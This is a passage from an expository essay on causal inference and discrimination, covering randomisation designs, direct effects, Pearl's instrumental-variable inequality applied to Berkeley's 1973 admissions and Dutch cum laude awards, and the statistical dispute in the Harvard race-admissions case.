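In a label randomisation, people choose their departments as before, and a coin toss decides whether each file reaches the department marked female or male. *Causality from the Point of View of Statistics* (2019) describes a similar test for a hiring committee, which might receive no clue to the applicant's sex, or a false, fixed or random one. The experiment changes what the committee believes about the applicant, not the applicant. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (2020) similarly defines discrimination by prosecutors as the effect of the race the prosecutor perceives, which may differ from the race the arresting officer perceived.

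In the department model, Engineering accepts 80 percent of the files marked female and 60 percent of those marked male, and Humanities accepts 40 percent and 20 percent. The strength model gives the same rates, because all Engineering applicants are strong and all Humanities applicants are weak. In the score model, the mark has no effect. Engineering has 200 files with a score of 80 and 1,800 with a score of 60, so it accepts 62 percent of the files with each mark, and Humanities accepts 38 percent.

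The next table compares these results with the original records. Each cell gives the percentage accepted, first for women (or files marked female) and then for men (or files marked male).

| What the experimenter assigns by lot | Department | Model 1 (department) | Model 2 (score) | Model 3 (strength) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Engineering | 80 / 60 | 80 / 60 | 80 / 60 |
| | Humanities | 40 / 20 | 40 / 20 | 40 / 20 |
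| Department | Engineering | 80 / 60 | 44 / 56 | 44 / 56 |
| | Humanities | 40 / 20 | 44 / 56 | 44 / 56 |
| Stated sex | Engineering | 80 / 60 | 62 / 62 | 80 / 60 |
| | Humanities | 40 / 20 | 38 / 38 | 40 / 20 |
| Department and stated sex | Engineering | 80 / 60 | 50 / 50 | 60 / 40 |
| | Humanities | 40 / 20 | 50 / 50 | 60 / 40 |

It takes both experiments to separate all three models, because each experiment alone leaves a different pair that fits the results. A university that assigned only departments by lot, and found acceptance rates of 44 and 56 percent, would not know whether its committees ignore sex or favour women by 20 points. A university that assigned only the stated sex, and found a 20-point gap, would know that its committees favour women but not whether women would gain by applying to Engineering.

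The last two rows of the table show that a single trial can serve both purposes. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) calls this a factorial design and notes that the experimenter must be able to set the mediator directly. *Statistically equivalent models with different causal structures* (2023) discusses the same problem in research on how far students see themselves as physics people. It repeats a recommendation to run two experiments, one that manipulates the supposed cause and one that manipulates the mediator.

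Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, warn that such a pair of experiments does not in general reveal how much of an effect passes through the mediator. Because people may respond differently, the cause can raise the mediator on average, and the mediator can raise the outcome on average, even when the average effect through the mediator is negative. The experiments on the invented university are easier to interpret because they only need to distinguish between three fully specified models.

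### Controlled and natural direct effects

The department lottery measures what Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper first published in 2001, calls a controlled direct effect. It is the effect of sex on admission when an intervention sets the department:

```
CDE(d) = P(A = 1 | do(S = 1), do(D = d)) − P(A = 1 | do(S = 0), do(D = d))
```

Nobody can assign an applicant's sex, but in all three models nothing affects both sex and admission. The controlled direct effect of being a woman in each department is therefore the lottery's acceptance rate for women minus its rate for men. In both departments, this effect is +20 percentage points in the department model and −12 percentage points in the other two.

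Bhadane and colleagues consider one possible criterion of fairness for Berkeley, which is that the controlled direct effect of sex on admission is zero in every department. By that criterion, all three invented universities are unfair, including the one where a computer looks only at test scores. Fixing the department blocks only the paths that run through it, so any effect of sex on admission through qualifications remains in the result.

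The 12-point gap in the score model consists entirely of such an effect. In the strength model, the gap is the sum of two opposing effects. If women were strong as often as men, the departments would accept 76 percent of them, 20 points above the men's rate. Fewer women are strong, which lowers their rate by 32 points to 44 percent, 12 points below the men's.

A gap in women's favour can also come from qualifications. Zaman and Salahuddin describe a model in which the departments consider only grades. Engineering accepts 90 percent of applicants with an A, 70 percent with a B and 50 percent with a C, while Humanities accepts 60, 30 and 10 percent. Among women, 60 percent have an A, 30 percent a B and 10 percent a C, and among men the shares are reversed. They state that this gives exactly the original pattern, but Humanities would accept 46 percent of women and 21 percent of men. Lowering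 its rate for A students from 60 to 50 percent gives the right figures. If applicants were then assigned to departments by lottery, the acceptance rate would be 20 percentage points higher for women than for men in both departments, as in the department model. But changing the sex on the files would make no difference, because neither department considers sex.

Pearl's formal definition of a direct effect is stricter than the department lottery because it holds fixed every other direct cause of the decision, which would include scores, strength or grades. By this definition, the direct effect is zero in the score model and 20 points in the strength model. Readers can therefore interpret a reported direct effect only if they know which variables were held fixed.

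The natural direct effect is the effect of changing only the sex stated on the application, as in the thought experiment with Berkeley's forms. If every woman's file said "male", the number of women accepted, out of 2,000, would fall from 880 to 480 in the department and strength models and stay at 880 in the score model. A US appeals court asked for this comparison in Carson v. Bethlehem Steel (1996), which Pearl quotes, when it said the central question was whether the employer would have done the same if the employee had been of a different race, sex or religion and nothing else had changed.

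The two kinds of direct effect can differ widely. Suppose Engineering favours women by 20 points and Humanities treats the sexes alike. The controlled direct effect is 20 points in Engineering and zero in Humanities. The natural direct effect for the women who applied is only 2 points, because one in ten of them chose Engineering. The controlled effect is useful for identifying which department to reform, and the natural effect for measuring how much the practice changed these women's overall acceptance rate.

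In general, the natural direct effect is also harder to measure. Pearl explains the difficulty with a drug that gives some patients headaches, for which they take aspirin. To find the drug's natural direct effect, an experimenter would have to treat each patient while holding aspirin at the amount that patient would take without treatment. No patient can be treated and untreated at once, so even a trial that randomises the drug and the aspirin does not generally identify the effect. An admissions file avoids this problem. It already records the applicant's choices, so an experimenter can copy it and change one word.

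There is some dispute about whether changing one word captures the effect of belonging to a group. *Which Effect of Race?* (Leavitt, 2026) distinguishes the all-else-equal effect, where two people differ only in stated race, from a within-race effect, where each person also has traits typical of their race. Leavitt argues that both are causal effects, that randomisation can recover either, and that which to use depends on the research question. The choice can change the result, as in Leavitt's reanalysis of an experiment about political candidates, which found that Hispanic voters favoured Hispanic candidates under the within-race effect but found no such preference with all else equal.

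The two experiments at the invented university match this distinction closely. Changing the stated sex compares files that are otherwise equal, while the department lottery compares typical files from women with typical files from men. In the strength model, changing the stated sex shows a 20-point advantage for women, and the lottery shows a 12-point advantage for men. Both figures describe how the same committees respond, but only the first isolates the use of sex, because committees that judged only strength would also produce a gap in the lottery.

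### What would go wrong with a real lottery

Graduate departments expect different preparation, so a real department lottery would send people to fields they had never studied. Bhadane and colleagues mention that department-specific technical skills likely affect both where people apply and whether they get in. Suppose that Engineering accepts 60 percent of people with enough mathematics and nobody else, and that 90 percent of men and 10 percent of women have enough. After a lottery, it would accept 54 percent of men and 6 percent of women. This 48-point gap would reflect the mathematics requirement, and most of the rejected women would never have applied to Engineering. A university could limit the lottery to people qualified for either of two neighbouring fields, but it would then learn only about those people.

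Applicants might also withdraw after learning which department the lottery had assigned them to. If half of the weak women sent to Engineering in the strength model did so, the department would be left with 100 strong and 450 weak women, and its acceptance rate for women would rise from 44 to 47 percent. More withdrawals would bring back the confounding that the lottery removed. The university could instead ask departments for trial verdicts on files they would not actually decide, without telling the applicants. But committees may judge less carefully when their verdicts have no effect.

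The calculations also assume that departments can accept everyone who meets their standard. Engineering originally accepted 1,240 people, and in the department model it would accept 1,400 after the lottery. If it had only 1,240 places, it would have to raise its standard, so the lottery would change the rule it was supposed to measure. Including only a small share of the applicants in the lottery would largely avoid this.

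Committees might also notice the experiment. An engineering committee that receives a personal statement about medieval poetry, for example, will know that something is unusual. This could violate a necessary assumption that Imai and colleagues call consistency, which is that a person with a given value of the mediator must have the same outcome whether the person chose that value or the experimenter assigned it. This often means that subjects must not know about the manipulation. In a study of magnetic brain stimulation that Imai and colleagues cite, every participant wore the same apparatus and none knew whether it was active.

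Label randomisation has a similar problem, because other parts of the file may indicate the applicant's sex. A recommendation letter may say "she", or the file may mention a women's college. If these clues contradict the stated sex, the committee may become suspicious or ignore the label, and the experimenter no longer controls which sex the committee believes the applicant to be.

### Experiments that a university could run

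The easiest experiment to arrange uses duplicate files. Imai and colleagues propose a version for hiring, adapted from a well-known experiment with invented résumés. Researchers would collect real résumés from Black applicants and send out some copies unchanged and others under white-sounding names. This would measure the natural direct effect for people who are actually looking for work, whereas the experiment with invented résumés measures a controlled direct effect at whatever qualifications the researchers made up. At a university, researchers could do the same with women's files, putting men's names on some copies and editing the letters to match.

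A reviewer who saw both copies of a file would probably notice, and might compare the second with the first. Imai and colleagues therefore suggest randomly assigning the copies to different employers. A university could likewise assign them to different reviewers. Some reviewers may be stricter than others, but random assignment makes such differences cancel on average.

Departments could also assign ordinary files to reviewers by lot, much as some courts assign cases to judges almost at random. Each reviewer would then get a similar mix of men and women. If one reviewer recommended women far more often than the others did, relative to men, the department would know that the choice of reviewer affected the recommendations. This comparison would not reveal a bias that all the reviewers shared.

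Instead of running the department lottery, a university could encourage people to apply to a department without assigning them to it. Suppose that, before women apply, it offers a random half of them a fee waiver for Engineering, and that the offer raises the share who apply there from 10 to 30 percent. In the department model, the acceptance rate is 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 40 = 52 percent for women who received the offer and 44 percent for the rest. Since the offer led 20 percent of its recipients to apply to Engineering instead of elsewhere, the 8-point difference implies that applying there raised those women's chances of acceptance by 8 / 0.2 = 40 points. In the score and strength models, both halves have an acceptance rate of 44 percent.

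This calculation assumes that the waiver affects admission only through the choice of department, and that it does not discourage anyone from applying to Engineering. The result applies only to the women who changed their plans because of the offer. Women who would never consider Engineering might fare differently there. Imai and colleagues stress this limit for encouragement designs in general.

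All of these experiments need enough applicants. For a comparison of two acceptance rates p1 and p2, the usual approximation for the number of people in each group is:

```
n = 7.85 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²
```

The constant 7.85 gives a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is no gap and an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of the stated size. To detect a gap between 44 and 56 percent in a department lottery, a university would need about 270 people of each sex in each department, or about 1,080 for two departments. Berkeley's six largest departments had 1,835 women applicants in 1973, so an even lottery would have sent about 306 to each, which is just enough. An even lottery across all 101 departments would have sent only about 43 women to each, which is too few.

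Detecting a 20-point effect of the stated sex takes only about 80 files with each label in each department. Testing the fee waiver takes about 610 women in each half, because most women ignore the offer. Halving the gap between two groups roughly quadruples the number of people required. Behera and Payal ran into the same difficulty when they simulated monitoring AI agents for harm to particular groups. They varied the size of the gap, the rarity of the group and the share of missing outcomes, and their main method reached reliable verdicts within 20,000 observations in only four of 18 combinations.

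### Whether the score is fair

If both experiments supported the score model, they would show that the departments did not use applicants' sex, but not that equally promising men and women had equal chances, because that depends on whether the test is fair. Suppose that every woman's promise is 12 points higher than her score, while men's scores are accurate. Women who scored 80 and 40 then have a promise of 92 and 52, and the average woman is as promising as the average man, at 56. A department lottery would still produce acceptance rates of 44 and 56 percent, and changing the sex on the files would still have no effect. Women would suffer discrimination through the test in the broader sense that Bohren and colleagues call total discrimination, even though the computer that applied the test ignored their sex.

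Scores on a fair test could also reflect an earlier injustice, such as the unequal preparation in mathematics that concerned Bickel and colleagues. Zanna and colleagues note that one analyst may treat a variable such as education as a legitimate mediator while another treats it as a proxy for accumulated disadvantage. They see this disagreement as partly moral, so better data may not resolve it.

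Whether the test understates women's promise is a factual question, but answering it requires evidence from outside the admissions process. Researchers could compare how men and women with the same score perform after they enroll. If the women consistently did better, that would suggest the test understates their promise, although the comparison would leave out everyone the university rejected.

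## What the Berkeley figures can rule out without an experiment

Berkeley never assigned applicants to departments at random or changed the sex on their files, so anyone studying its 1973 admissions has to work with the recorded decisions. Bhadane and colleagues asked what those records can prove if, as Kruskal suggested, a hidden cause may affect both the choice of department and the decision. They found a test that can sometimes prove that sex affected admission by a route other than department. The test detected no such effect at Berkeley, and they called the university's fairness "undecidable". The test could not have detected one there, because applications were spread over too many departments.

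### If there is no hidden common cause

Bhadane and colleagues begin with the simpler case, in which nothing unrecorded affects both department and admission. They compare four definitions of a fair university:

- Observational: within each department, men and women have the same acceptance rate.
- Interventional: the controlled direct effect of sex is zero in every department.
- Counterfactual: no department would have decided differently about any applicant if that person's sex had been different.
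- Graphical: the causal diagram has no arrow from sex to admission.

The last two definitions are equivalent and stricter than the other two, so a university that meets them meets all four. But Bhadane and colleagues prove that all four allow the same sets of records. An analyst with only the records therefore has just one test for all four, which is whether admission is independent of sex within departments.

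If acceptance rates within a department differ by more than chance allows, the university is unfair by all four definitions. Equal rates do not prove that it is fair. Bhadane and colleagues show this with a small model that works like a department where two readers divide the files at random. One reader accepts every woman and no men, and the other accepts every man and no women. Both sexes have an acceptance rate of 50 percent, although every decision depends on the applicant's sex. An exact balance would be a strange coincidence, but a statistical test could also miss a rough one. A department with no women applicants passes automatically, however it would have treated them.

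Kusner and colleagues proposed a definition of fairness in 2017 that gives a different answer. It requires that the decision would have been the same if the applicant had been of the other sex from the start, even if they would then have chosen a different department. Bhadane and colleagues show that this implies equal acceptance rates between men and women for the whole university. Berkeley's gap of almost 10 points would therefore be unfair by this definition even if every committee ignored sex.

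Bhadane and colleagues repeat the original finding that there was too little evidence to reject equal acceptance rates for men and women within departments. But the evidence is strong enough in the six largest departments, which they use for their own analysis. The counts in the University of Toronto's *The Berkeley Graduate Admissions Data* give a chi-squared statistic of 19.9 with six degrees of freedom, and chance would produce a value at least that high about three times in a thousand if the rates were equal. Department A alone contributes 17.2 of the 19.9. So if there was no hidden common cause, the figures are evidence that department A favoured women.

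### The instrumental-variable inequality

Suppose a hidden variable U may affect both department and admission, but is equally distributed among men and women. Comparing acceptance rates within departments is then no longer a valid test. But if sex affects admission only through department, sex is an instrument, the statistical term for a variable that affects an outcome only through one other variable and shares no hidden cause with the outcome. The randomly offered fee waiver for Engineering was an instrument for the choice of department.

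Judea Pearl found a condition that the data must satisfy in every such model. He published it in 1995 in *On the Testability of Causal Models with Latent and Instrumental Variables*. For each department, take the share of all men who applied there and got in, and the same share of all women, and keep the larger of the two. Then take the shares who applied there and did not get in, and again keep the larger. The two numbers may not add up to more than 1:

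```
max over s of P(D = d, A = 1 | S = s)  +  max over s of P(D = d, A = 0 | S = s)  ≤  1
```

These are shares of all the men or all the women who applied to the university, not just those who applied to the department. In the invented university with two departments, Engineering accepted 1,080 of the 2,000 men (0.54) and 160 of the 2,000 women (0.08). It rejected 720 men (0.36) and 40 women (0.02). The sum is 0.54 + 0.36 = 0.90, so Engineering satisfies the inequality.

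To see why the limit is 1, suppose that Engineering's decision about a person depends on hidden characteristics and luck but not on sex. If Engineering considered everyone, it would accept the same fraction q of women and of men, since the hidden characteristics are equally common in both sexes. The women who applied there and got in are among the women it would accept, so they make up at most q of all women, and the same is true of the men. By the same reasoning, the people who applied there and were rejected make up at most 1 − q of either sex. The sum is therefore at most q + (1 − q) = 1.

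Some records violate the inequality. At a hypothetical university with 1,000 applicants of each sex, 800 men and 800 women apply to Law, which accepts 640 of the men and 240 of the women. Law therefore accepts 64 percent of all male applicants to the university, so q must be at least 0.64. It also rejects 560 women, or 56 percent of all female applicants, so q can be at most 0.44. No value of q meets both limits, and the sum is 0.64 + 0.56 = 1.20. Sex must affect admission to Law by some route other than department, and no hidden cause that is equally common in men and women could produce these figures without that effect.

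This test only works for a department that attracts a large share of both the male and the female applicants. The sum can never exceed the share of men who applied to the department plus the share of women who did. If 80 percent of each sex apply to a department, their acceptance rates must differ by more than 25 points to violate the inequality. If half of each sex apply, no difference can violate it. Engineering attracted 10 percent of the women and 90 percent of the men, so it would have satisfied the inequality even if it had accepted every man and rejected every woman.

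### Why satisfying the inequality does not prove fairness

Pearl showed that the inequality holds whenever sex affects admission only through department. Bhadane and colleagues prove the converse for two sexes, two possible decisions and any finite number of departments. In these cases, if the records satisfy the inequality, some model in which sex affects admission only through department reproduces them exactly.

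The invented university must therefore have such an explanation. None of the three earlier models provides one, because in each of them sex also affects admission by another route. But the following model does. Suppose that the 2,000 men and 2,000 women have the same mix of abilities and differ only in where they apply:

| Kind of applicant | Number of each sex | Women who choose Engineering | Men who choose Engineering |
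|---|---|---|---|
| Both departments would accept them | 800 | 80 | 760 |
| Only Engineering would accept them | 400 | 80 | 320 |
| Neither would accept them | 800 | 40 | 720 |

As in the original records, Engineering accepts 160 of its 200 women and 1,080 of its 1,800 men, and Humanities accepts 720 of its 1,800 women and 40 of its 200 men. Women's acceptance rate is 20 points higher than men's in both departments, although neither department treats the sexes differently. If applicants were assigned to departments by lottery, Engineering would accept 60 percent of each sex and Humanities would accept 40 percent. The same records therefore fit a controlled direct effect of +20 points, −12 points or zero.

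The inequality can hold even when sex affects admission, as it does in the department model, where committees favour women by 20 points. In *Causality, AI and Ethics*, a talk based on the Berkeley analysis, Zeitler wrongly states on one slide that the inequality fails if sex affects admission, but correctly states on a later slide that a violation would imply an effect.

The test can therefore return "unfair" or "undecidable", but never "fair", whatever the acceptance rates. Other causal questions can have all three kinds of answer. *Testing Partially-Identifiable Causal Queries Using Ternary Tests* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2026) proposes tests that report "yes", "no" or "unidentifiable" for such questions. One of its examples is whether a treatment would work for at least a given share of patients if everyone received it.

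The invented university illustrates all three answers. Engineering would accept at least half of all the men if they all applied there, because it has already accepted 54 percent of them. Humanities would accept fewer than half of all the women if they all applied there, because it has already rejected 54 percent of them. The records don't show whether Engineering would accept at least half of all the women, because 90 percent of them never applied there.

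### Bounds on the controlled direct effect

The same reasoning gives a range for the controlled direct effect in each department, which is the gap we would measure in a department lottery. Of the 1,835 women who applied to Berkeley's six largest departments, department A accepted 89 (4.9 percent) and rejected 19 (1.0 percent). The rest applied elsewhere, and nobody knows what department A would have decided about them. If all 1,835 had applied there, it might have accepted anywhere from 4.9 to 99.0 percent.

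Of the 2,691 men, department A accepted 19.0 percent and rejected 11.6 percent, so it might have accepted between 19.0 and 88.4 percent of them all. The effect of being a woman therefore lies between 4.9 − 88.4, or about −84 percentage points, and 99.0 − 19.0, or about +80. Cai, Kuroki and colleagues (2008), in *Bounds on Direct Effect in the Presence of Confounded Intermediate Variables*, derived the general formulas:

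```
lowest  = P(D = d, A = 1 | S = 1) + P(D = d, A = 0 | S = 0) − 1
highest = 1 − P(D = d, A = 0 | S = 1) − P(D = d, A = 1 | S = 0)
```

Bhadane and colleagues point out that this range includes zero exactly when the department satisfies the inequality. For the imaginary Law department, the range is −60 to −20 points, so being a woman lowers the chance of admission there by at least 20 points. For Berkeley's six largest departments, the results are:

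| Department | Sum in the inequality | Highest sum that any decisions could give | Bounds on the effect of being a woman, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.31 | 0.37 | −84 to +80 |
| B | 0.21 | 0.22 | −91 to +86 |
| C | 0.32 | 0.44 | −81 to +74 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.36 | −82 to +82 |
| E | 0.21 | 0.29 | −90 to +82 |
| F | 0.19 | 0.32 | −86 to +82 |

None of the sums comes near 1, and none could have. Department C received applications from 12 percent of the men and 32 percent of the women, so even if it had accepted every man and rejected every woman, its sum would have been only 0.44.

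### The test on the Berkeley data

Bhadane and colleagues also allowed for chance variation in the counts. They started from a flat prior, which favours no particular set of probabilities for the 24 combinations of sex, department and decision, and updated it with the Berkeley counts. They then drew a million sets of probabilities from the updated distribution. All of them satisfied the inequality, so the probability that it holds is at least 0.999996. A different test, from Wang, Robins and Richardson's *On falsification of the binary instrumental variable model* (2016), also found no violation.

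This near-certainty is about the inequality and is not evidence of how the committees behaved. In each of the six departments, the sex that applied there in greater proportion has both the larger accepted share and the larger rejected share, so the sum is the proportion of that sex who applied to the department. Department A's 0.31, for example, is the proportion of men who applied there, and it would be the same if the department had accepted 100 more men or 100 fewer. The million draws confirm that no department attracted most of the applicants, which was already clear from the table.

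"Undecidable" is still the right verdict, though people often overstate what the figures show. *Student Admissions at UC Berkeley*, the documentation for the dataset in the statistical software R, says statistical modelling shows that the apparent association between sex and admission "stems from" which departments men and women applied to. That conclusion follows only if there is no hidden common cause.

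Limiting the data to six departments also makes the bounds look tighter than they are. Among all applicants to Berkeley, fewer than 10 percent of the men and fewer than 3 percent of the women chose department A. For this full group, the range for the department's effect widens to between −94 and +93 points, which rules out almost no possible value.

### Cum laude doctorates in the Netherlands

Bhadane and colleagues applied the same test to a case where the gap persists within departments. Bol (2023), in *Gender inequality in cum laude distinctions for PhD students*, studied 5,239 people who earned doctorates at a large Dutch university between 2011 and 2021. The university awarded cum laude to 6.57 percent of the men and 3.68 percent of the women. Students cannot apply for the distinction, and the main supervisor starts the procedure. A committee of five to seven scholars must agree unanimously,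 and two outside referees must confirm the decision.

Simpson's paradox does not explain this gap. Men received the distinction at a higher rate than women in all six academic fields, and the distinction was most common in the social sciences, where most students were women. The gap was just as large among students with the same supervisor. If no hidden cause affects both field and distinction, the award procedure is unfair by all four definitions. When Bhadane and colleagues allowed for such a cause, another million draws produced no violation, and the verdict was again "undecidable".

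The inequality was bound to hold here too, because the distinction is so rare. With a gap of 2.9 points, it could be violated only if more than 97 percent of both the men and the women worked in the same field. The test is a poor guide to whether the award is fair, because it cannot detect a near-doubling of men's chances.

Bhadane and colleagues used only sex, field and award, but Bol's data also include the sex of the committee members. When all the members were men, 9.1 percent of male students and 3.3 percent of female students with the same supervisor received the distinction. When at least a quarter of the members were women, the gap disappeared. This is hard to explain if the only reason for the gap was that men wrote more of the very best dissertations, unless committees with more women judged different kinds of dissertation, which is possible because supervisors have an important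 say in choosing the committee.

Bol does not conclude that the gap is bias. He argues that adjusting for publications or citations would not solve the problem, because gender bias affects those measures too, and that only a controlled experiment that holds quality constant could identify the effect. Cursor's *Male PhD students more likely to obtain ‘cum laude’* reports that a later study at another Dutch university also found that men were more likely to receive the distinction and that quality did not account for it.

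### What a violation would mean

Even a violation would not show that a committee used applicants' sex, because the "direct" effect here covers every route from sex to admission except the choice of department. The imaginary Law department would have the same figures if it admitted everyone who passed a test that 80 percent of male and 30 percent of female applicants passed.

Selection before the application stage could also produce those figures. Perhaps men and women in the population do equally well on the test, but many of the most able women took jobs instead of applying to the university. High ability, the hidden cause, would then be less common among the women who applied than among the men who did. Pearl noted that a violation can mean either a direct effect or selection bias, and that careful randomisation rules out selection bias. Sex is assigned more or less at random at conception,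 but many things happen before a person applies to graduate school, so selection bias is still possible among applicants.

Even with these doubts, the Berkeley figures cannot settle whether there was discrimination. Bhadane and colleagues observe that allowing for selection only adds to the models that could explain the records. If the records cannot settle the question under the stricter assumptions, loosening those assumptions will not help.

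### Assumptions that would narrow the bounds

The bounds are wide because they allow any decision about people who applied elsewhere. If there were no hidden common cause, an assumption Kruskal questioned, Department A would have accepted those people at the same rates as its own applicants, and the effect there would be +20 points, apart from sampling error.

A weaker assumption is that people apply where their chances are good. Department A would then have accepted people who applied elsewhere at a rate no higher than that of its own applicants of the same sex. This narrows the range only to between −57 and +63 points. The assumption can also be false. In the strength model, for example, the women who did not apply to Humanities were stronger than those who did.

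An analyst could instead assume that department A's acceptance rate for people who applied elsewhere would have been within 10 points of its rate for actual applicants of the same sex. The effect of being a woman would then lie between +4 and +37 points, which is an advantage. If the limit is more than about 12 points, the range includes zero again. A critic can see from this how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn the conclusion. But nothing in the admissions table justifies any particular limit, and 12 points is not a lot. In the score model, Engineering accepts 80 percent of the women who apply and would accept only 40 percent of the women who don't, a difference of 40 points.

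With more detailed records, an analyst might be able to argue that some variables do not affect each other, and so exclude some models. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) tests a method of this kind on 50,000 simulated records. The method combines links that an algorithm infers from the data with outside knowledge of what could affect what, then computes bounds on the direct, indirect and total effects. The bounds can only be as reliable as that outside knowledge.

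Records of undergraduate subjects would also help by identifying people who had little choice of department. If 90 percent of both the men and the women with physics degrees applied to the physics department, we could estimate the gap between the acceptance rates the men and women would have if all of them applied. The bounds on that gap would be only 20 points apart, even with a hidden common cause. But the gap might not be an effect of sex, because discouragement during undergraduate physics could have left the women with physics degrees stronger on average than the men.

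## Race in American college admissions: the Harvard trial and the federal data of 2026

Berkeley's published records show each applicant's sex, department and decision. Harvard College's records contain hundreds of facts about each applicant, including grades, test scores and the marks that admissions officers gave for character. Two economists analysed the same Harvard files and still disagreed about whether the college discriminated against Asian Americans.

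An organisation called Students for Fair Admissions sued Harvard in 2014, alleging that the university systematically undervalued Asian Americans' personal qualities. Through the lawsuit, Peter Arcidiacono, the plaintiffs' expert, and David Card, Harvard's expert, got data on six years of applicants, for the classes of 2014 to 2019.

### Two estimates from the same files

The overall acceptance rates give no hint of discrimination against Asian Americans. Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom (2022), in *Asian American Discrimination in Harvard Admissions*, set aside recruited athletes and the children of alumni, donors and staff, whom Harvard treats differently. Among everyone else, Harvard accepted 5.1 percent of Asian Americans and 4.9 percent of white applicants. The comparison changes when applicants are divided into tenths by grades and test scores:

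| Academic tenth | White applicants | Accepted | Asian American applicants | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 4,963 | 15.3% | 7,225 | 12.7% |
| Second | 5,717 | 10.8% | 6,532 | 7.6% |
| Third | 6,478 | 7.5% | 5,316 | 5.1% |
| Fourth | 7,053 | 4.8% | 4,527 | 4.0% |
| Lowest six together | 33,240 | 1.8% | 16,708 | 1.3% |

Asian Americans trail in every row but lead overall because so many of them are in the top rows, which is Simpson's paradox again. But Harvard also considers many non-academic factors, so these gaps could reflect other differences between applicants.

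To allow for such differences, Arcidiacono and colleagues used a logit model, in which each characteristic multiplies an applicant's odds of admission by a fixed factor. The odds are the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection. For an Asian American man who is not from a disadvantaged background, they estimate that being treated as white would multiply the odds by 1.59. This would raise a 10 percent chance of admission (odds of 1 to 9) to 15 percent (odds of 1.59 to 9).

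In their preferred model, which covers 128,422 applicants and about 350 characteristics, being Asian American lowers the chance of admission by an average of 1.02 percentage points, from a base of about 5 percent. Across some 40,000 Asian American applicants, that is roughly 400 places over six years. The average includes many people who had almost no chance anyway. The estimated penalty is 0.02 points for the weaker half of Asian American applicants and 6.2 points for the strongest tenth.

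Card (2018) defended a different analysis in *Rebuttal Report of David Card, Ph.D*. He kept the athletes and the children of alumni, donors and staff, and fitted a separate model for each year. He also included the personal rating that Arcidiacono had left out, which is an admissions officer's mark for character.

| | Arcidiacono | Card |
|---|---|---|
| Athletes and children of alumni, donors and staff | Left out | Included |
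| Model | One for all six years | One for each year |
| Personal rating | Left out | Included |
| Average effect of being Asian American | −1.02 points | Less than 0.1 points, not statistically significant |

In his rebuttal in *Students for Fair Admissions, Inc. v. President and Fellows of Harvard College*, Arcidiacono argued that Card obscured any penalty by including many applicants with no realistic chance of admission, and that Card should have let the effect of race vary with other characteristics. The choice of sample seems to matter less than the personal rating. When Arcidiacono and colleagues added the children of alumni, donors and staff to their model, the penalty for ordinary applicants fell only from about 1.0 to 0.9 points.

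Adding the personal rating to the same model cut the penalty to 0.54 points, which was still statistically significant. Card's model shows no detectable penalty when it includes the rating, but Arcidiacono and colleagues point out that removing only the rating produces a significant one.

### Whether to hold the personal rating constant

The personal rating was meant to capture qualities such as likeability, courage and kindness. The best mark, a 1, meant "outstanding", and a 2 meant "very strong". Readers gave one of these two marks to 21.3 percent of white applicants and 17.6 percent of Asian American applicants.

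An invented example shows why the experts disagreed about how to treat this rating. Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Asian American applicants have identical academic records, and a college accepts 30 percent of those with a high personal rating and 2 percent of the rest.

| | White applicants | Accepted | Asian American applicants | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High personal rating | 200 | 60 | 150 | 45 |
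| Lower rating | 800 | 16 | 850 | 17 |
| Total | 1,000 | 76 (7.6%) | 1,000 | 62 (6.2%) |

The gap is 1.4 points when the analysis leaves out the rating, and it disappears when the rating is held constant. If 200 white and 150 Asian American applicants really had outstanding qualities, holding the rating constant correctly shows that the college treated equal applicants equally. But if 200 in each group had those qualities and readers marked down 50 of the Asian Americans, the rating itself is biased. Asian Americans then lost 14 places because of that bias, and holding the rating constant hides it. The data fit both explanations equally well because they include the rating but not the qualities behind it.

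Arcidiacono and colleagues offer several reasons to think that race affected Harvard's personal rating. Among applicants in the top academic tenth, 47 percent of Black applicants received a high personal rating, compared with 34 percent of Hispanic, 30 percent of white and 22 percent of Asian American applicants. The four groups rank in the same order on Harvard's overall rating, where readers were allowed to consider race. Alumni interviewers gave high personal marks to the same share of white and Asian American applicants, 50 percent. A similar analysis of the University of North Carolina's personal ratings shows no gap between these two groups.

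Card concluded that the rating did not reflect race, and that leaving it out discarded information that mattered to admissions. White and Asian American applicants differed on average in many ways, and admissions readers could learn things from essays and letters that the rest of the data did not capture. Some of Arcidiacono's figures are consistent with this. In the top academic tenth, 45 percent of white applicants and 38 percent of Asian Americans received a high mark for their school counsellors' letters. The letters may have described a real difference, or counsellors may have held the same stereotypes that the plaintiffs attributed to Harvard. Alumni interviewers also saw much less of the application than admissions readers did, so their marks are not a direct check on the rating.

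Arcidiacono and colleagues also argue that a group with stronger recorded characteristics is probably stronger on unrecorded ones too. Asian Americans were stronger academically than white applicants and about as strong on the other recorded characteristics, so it would be surprising if they were much weaker on the unrecorded ones. This argument is reasonable and puts some burden on Harvard to say what the unrecorded difference was, but it relies on an assumption about characteristics nobody measured.

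Unlike the bounds for Berkeley, the estimated penalties of 0.54 and 1.02 points depend on the model being right. Arcidiacono and colleagues call the smaller figure a plausible lower bound, but an unrecorded difference in applicants' essays could make the true penalty smaller still. Bias in the other ratings could make it larger than 1.02 points.

### What the courts decided

Judge Allison Burroughs ruled for Harvard in 2019. She agreed with Card on nearly every point of method, according to *Students for Fair Admissions Inc. v. President and Fellows of Harvard College* by Cornerstone Research, the consulting firm that supported Card's work. Burroughs accepted that Asian Americans received lower personal ratings, but thought that the figures did not explain why, and she found no intentional discrimination. *AI and Holistic Review* (2019) notes that she still suggested that Harvard train its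 staff on implicit bias and make them aware of racial disparities in the ratings.

On appeal, the *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors of Economics* (2020) defended Card's analysis as methodologically sound, while another group of economists defended Arcidiacono's. The appeals court upheld the ruling for Harvard.

The Supreme Court reversed the ruling in 2023. JURIST's *US DOJ accuses Yale School of Medicine of discrimination in admissions* summarises the decision as holding that race-based admissions programmes violate the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment. The Court did not reverse because it preferred Arcidiacono's model. Harvard openly considered race in favour of Black and Hispanic applicants, so the Court could decide the case without determining what explained Asian Americans' personal ratings.

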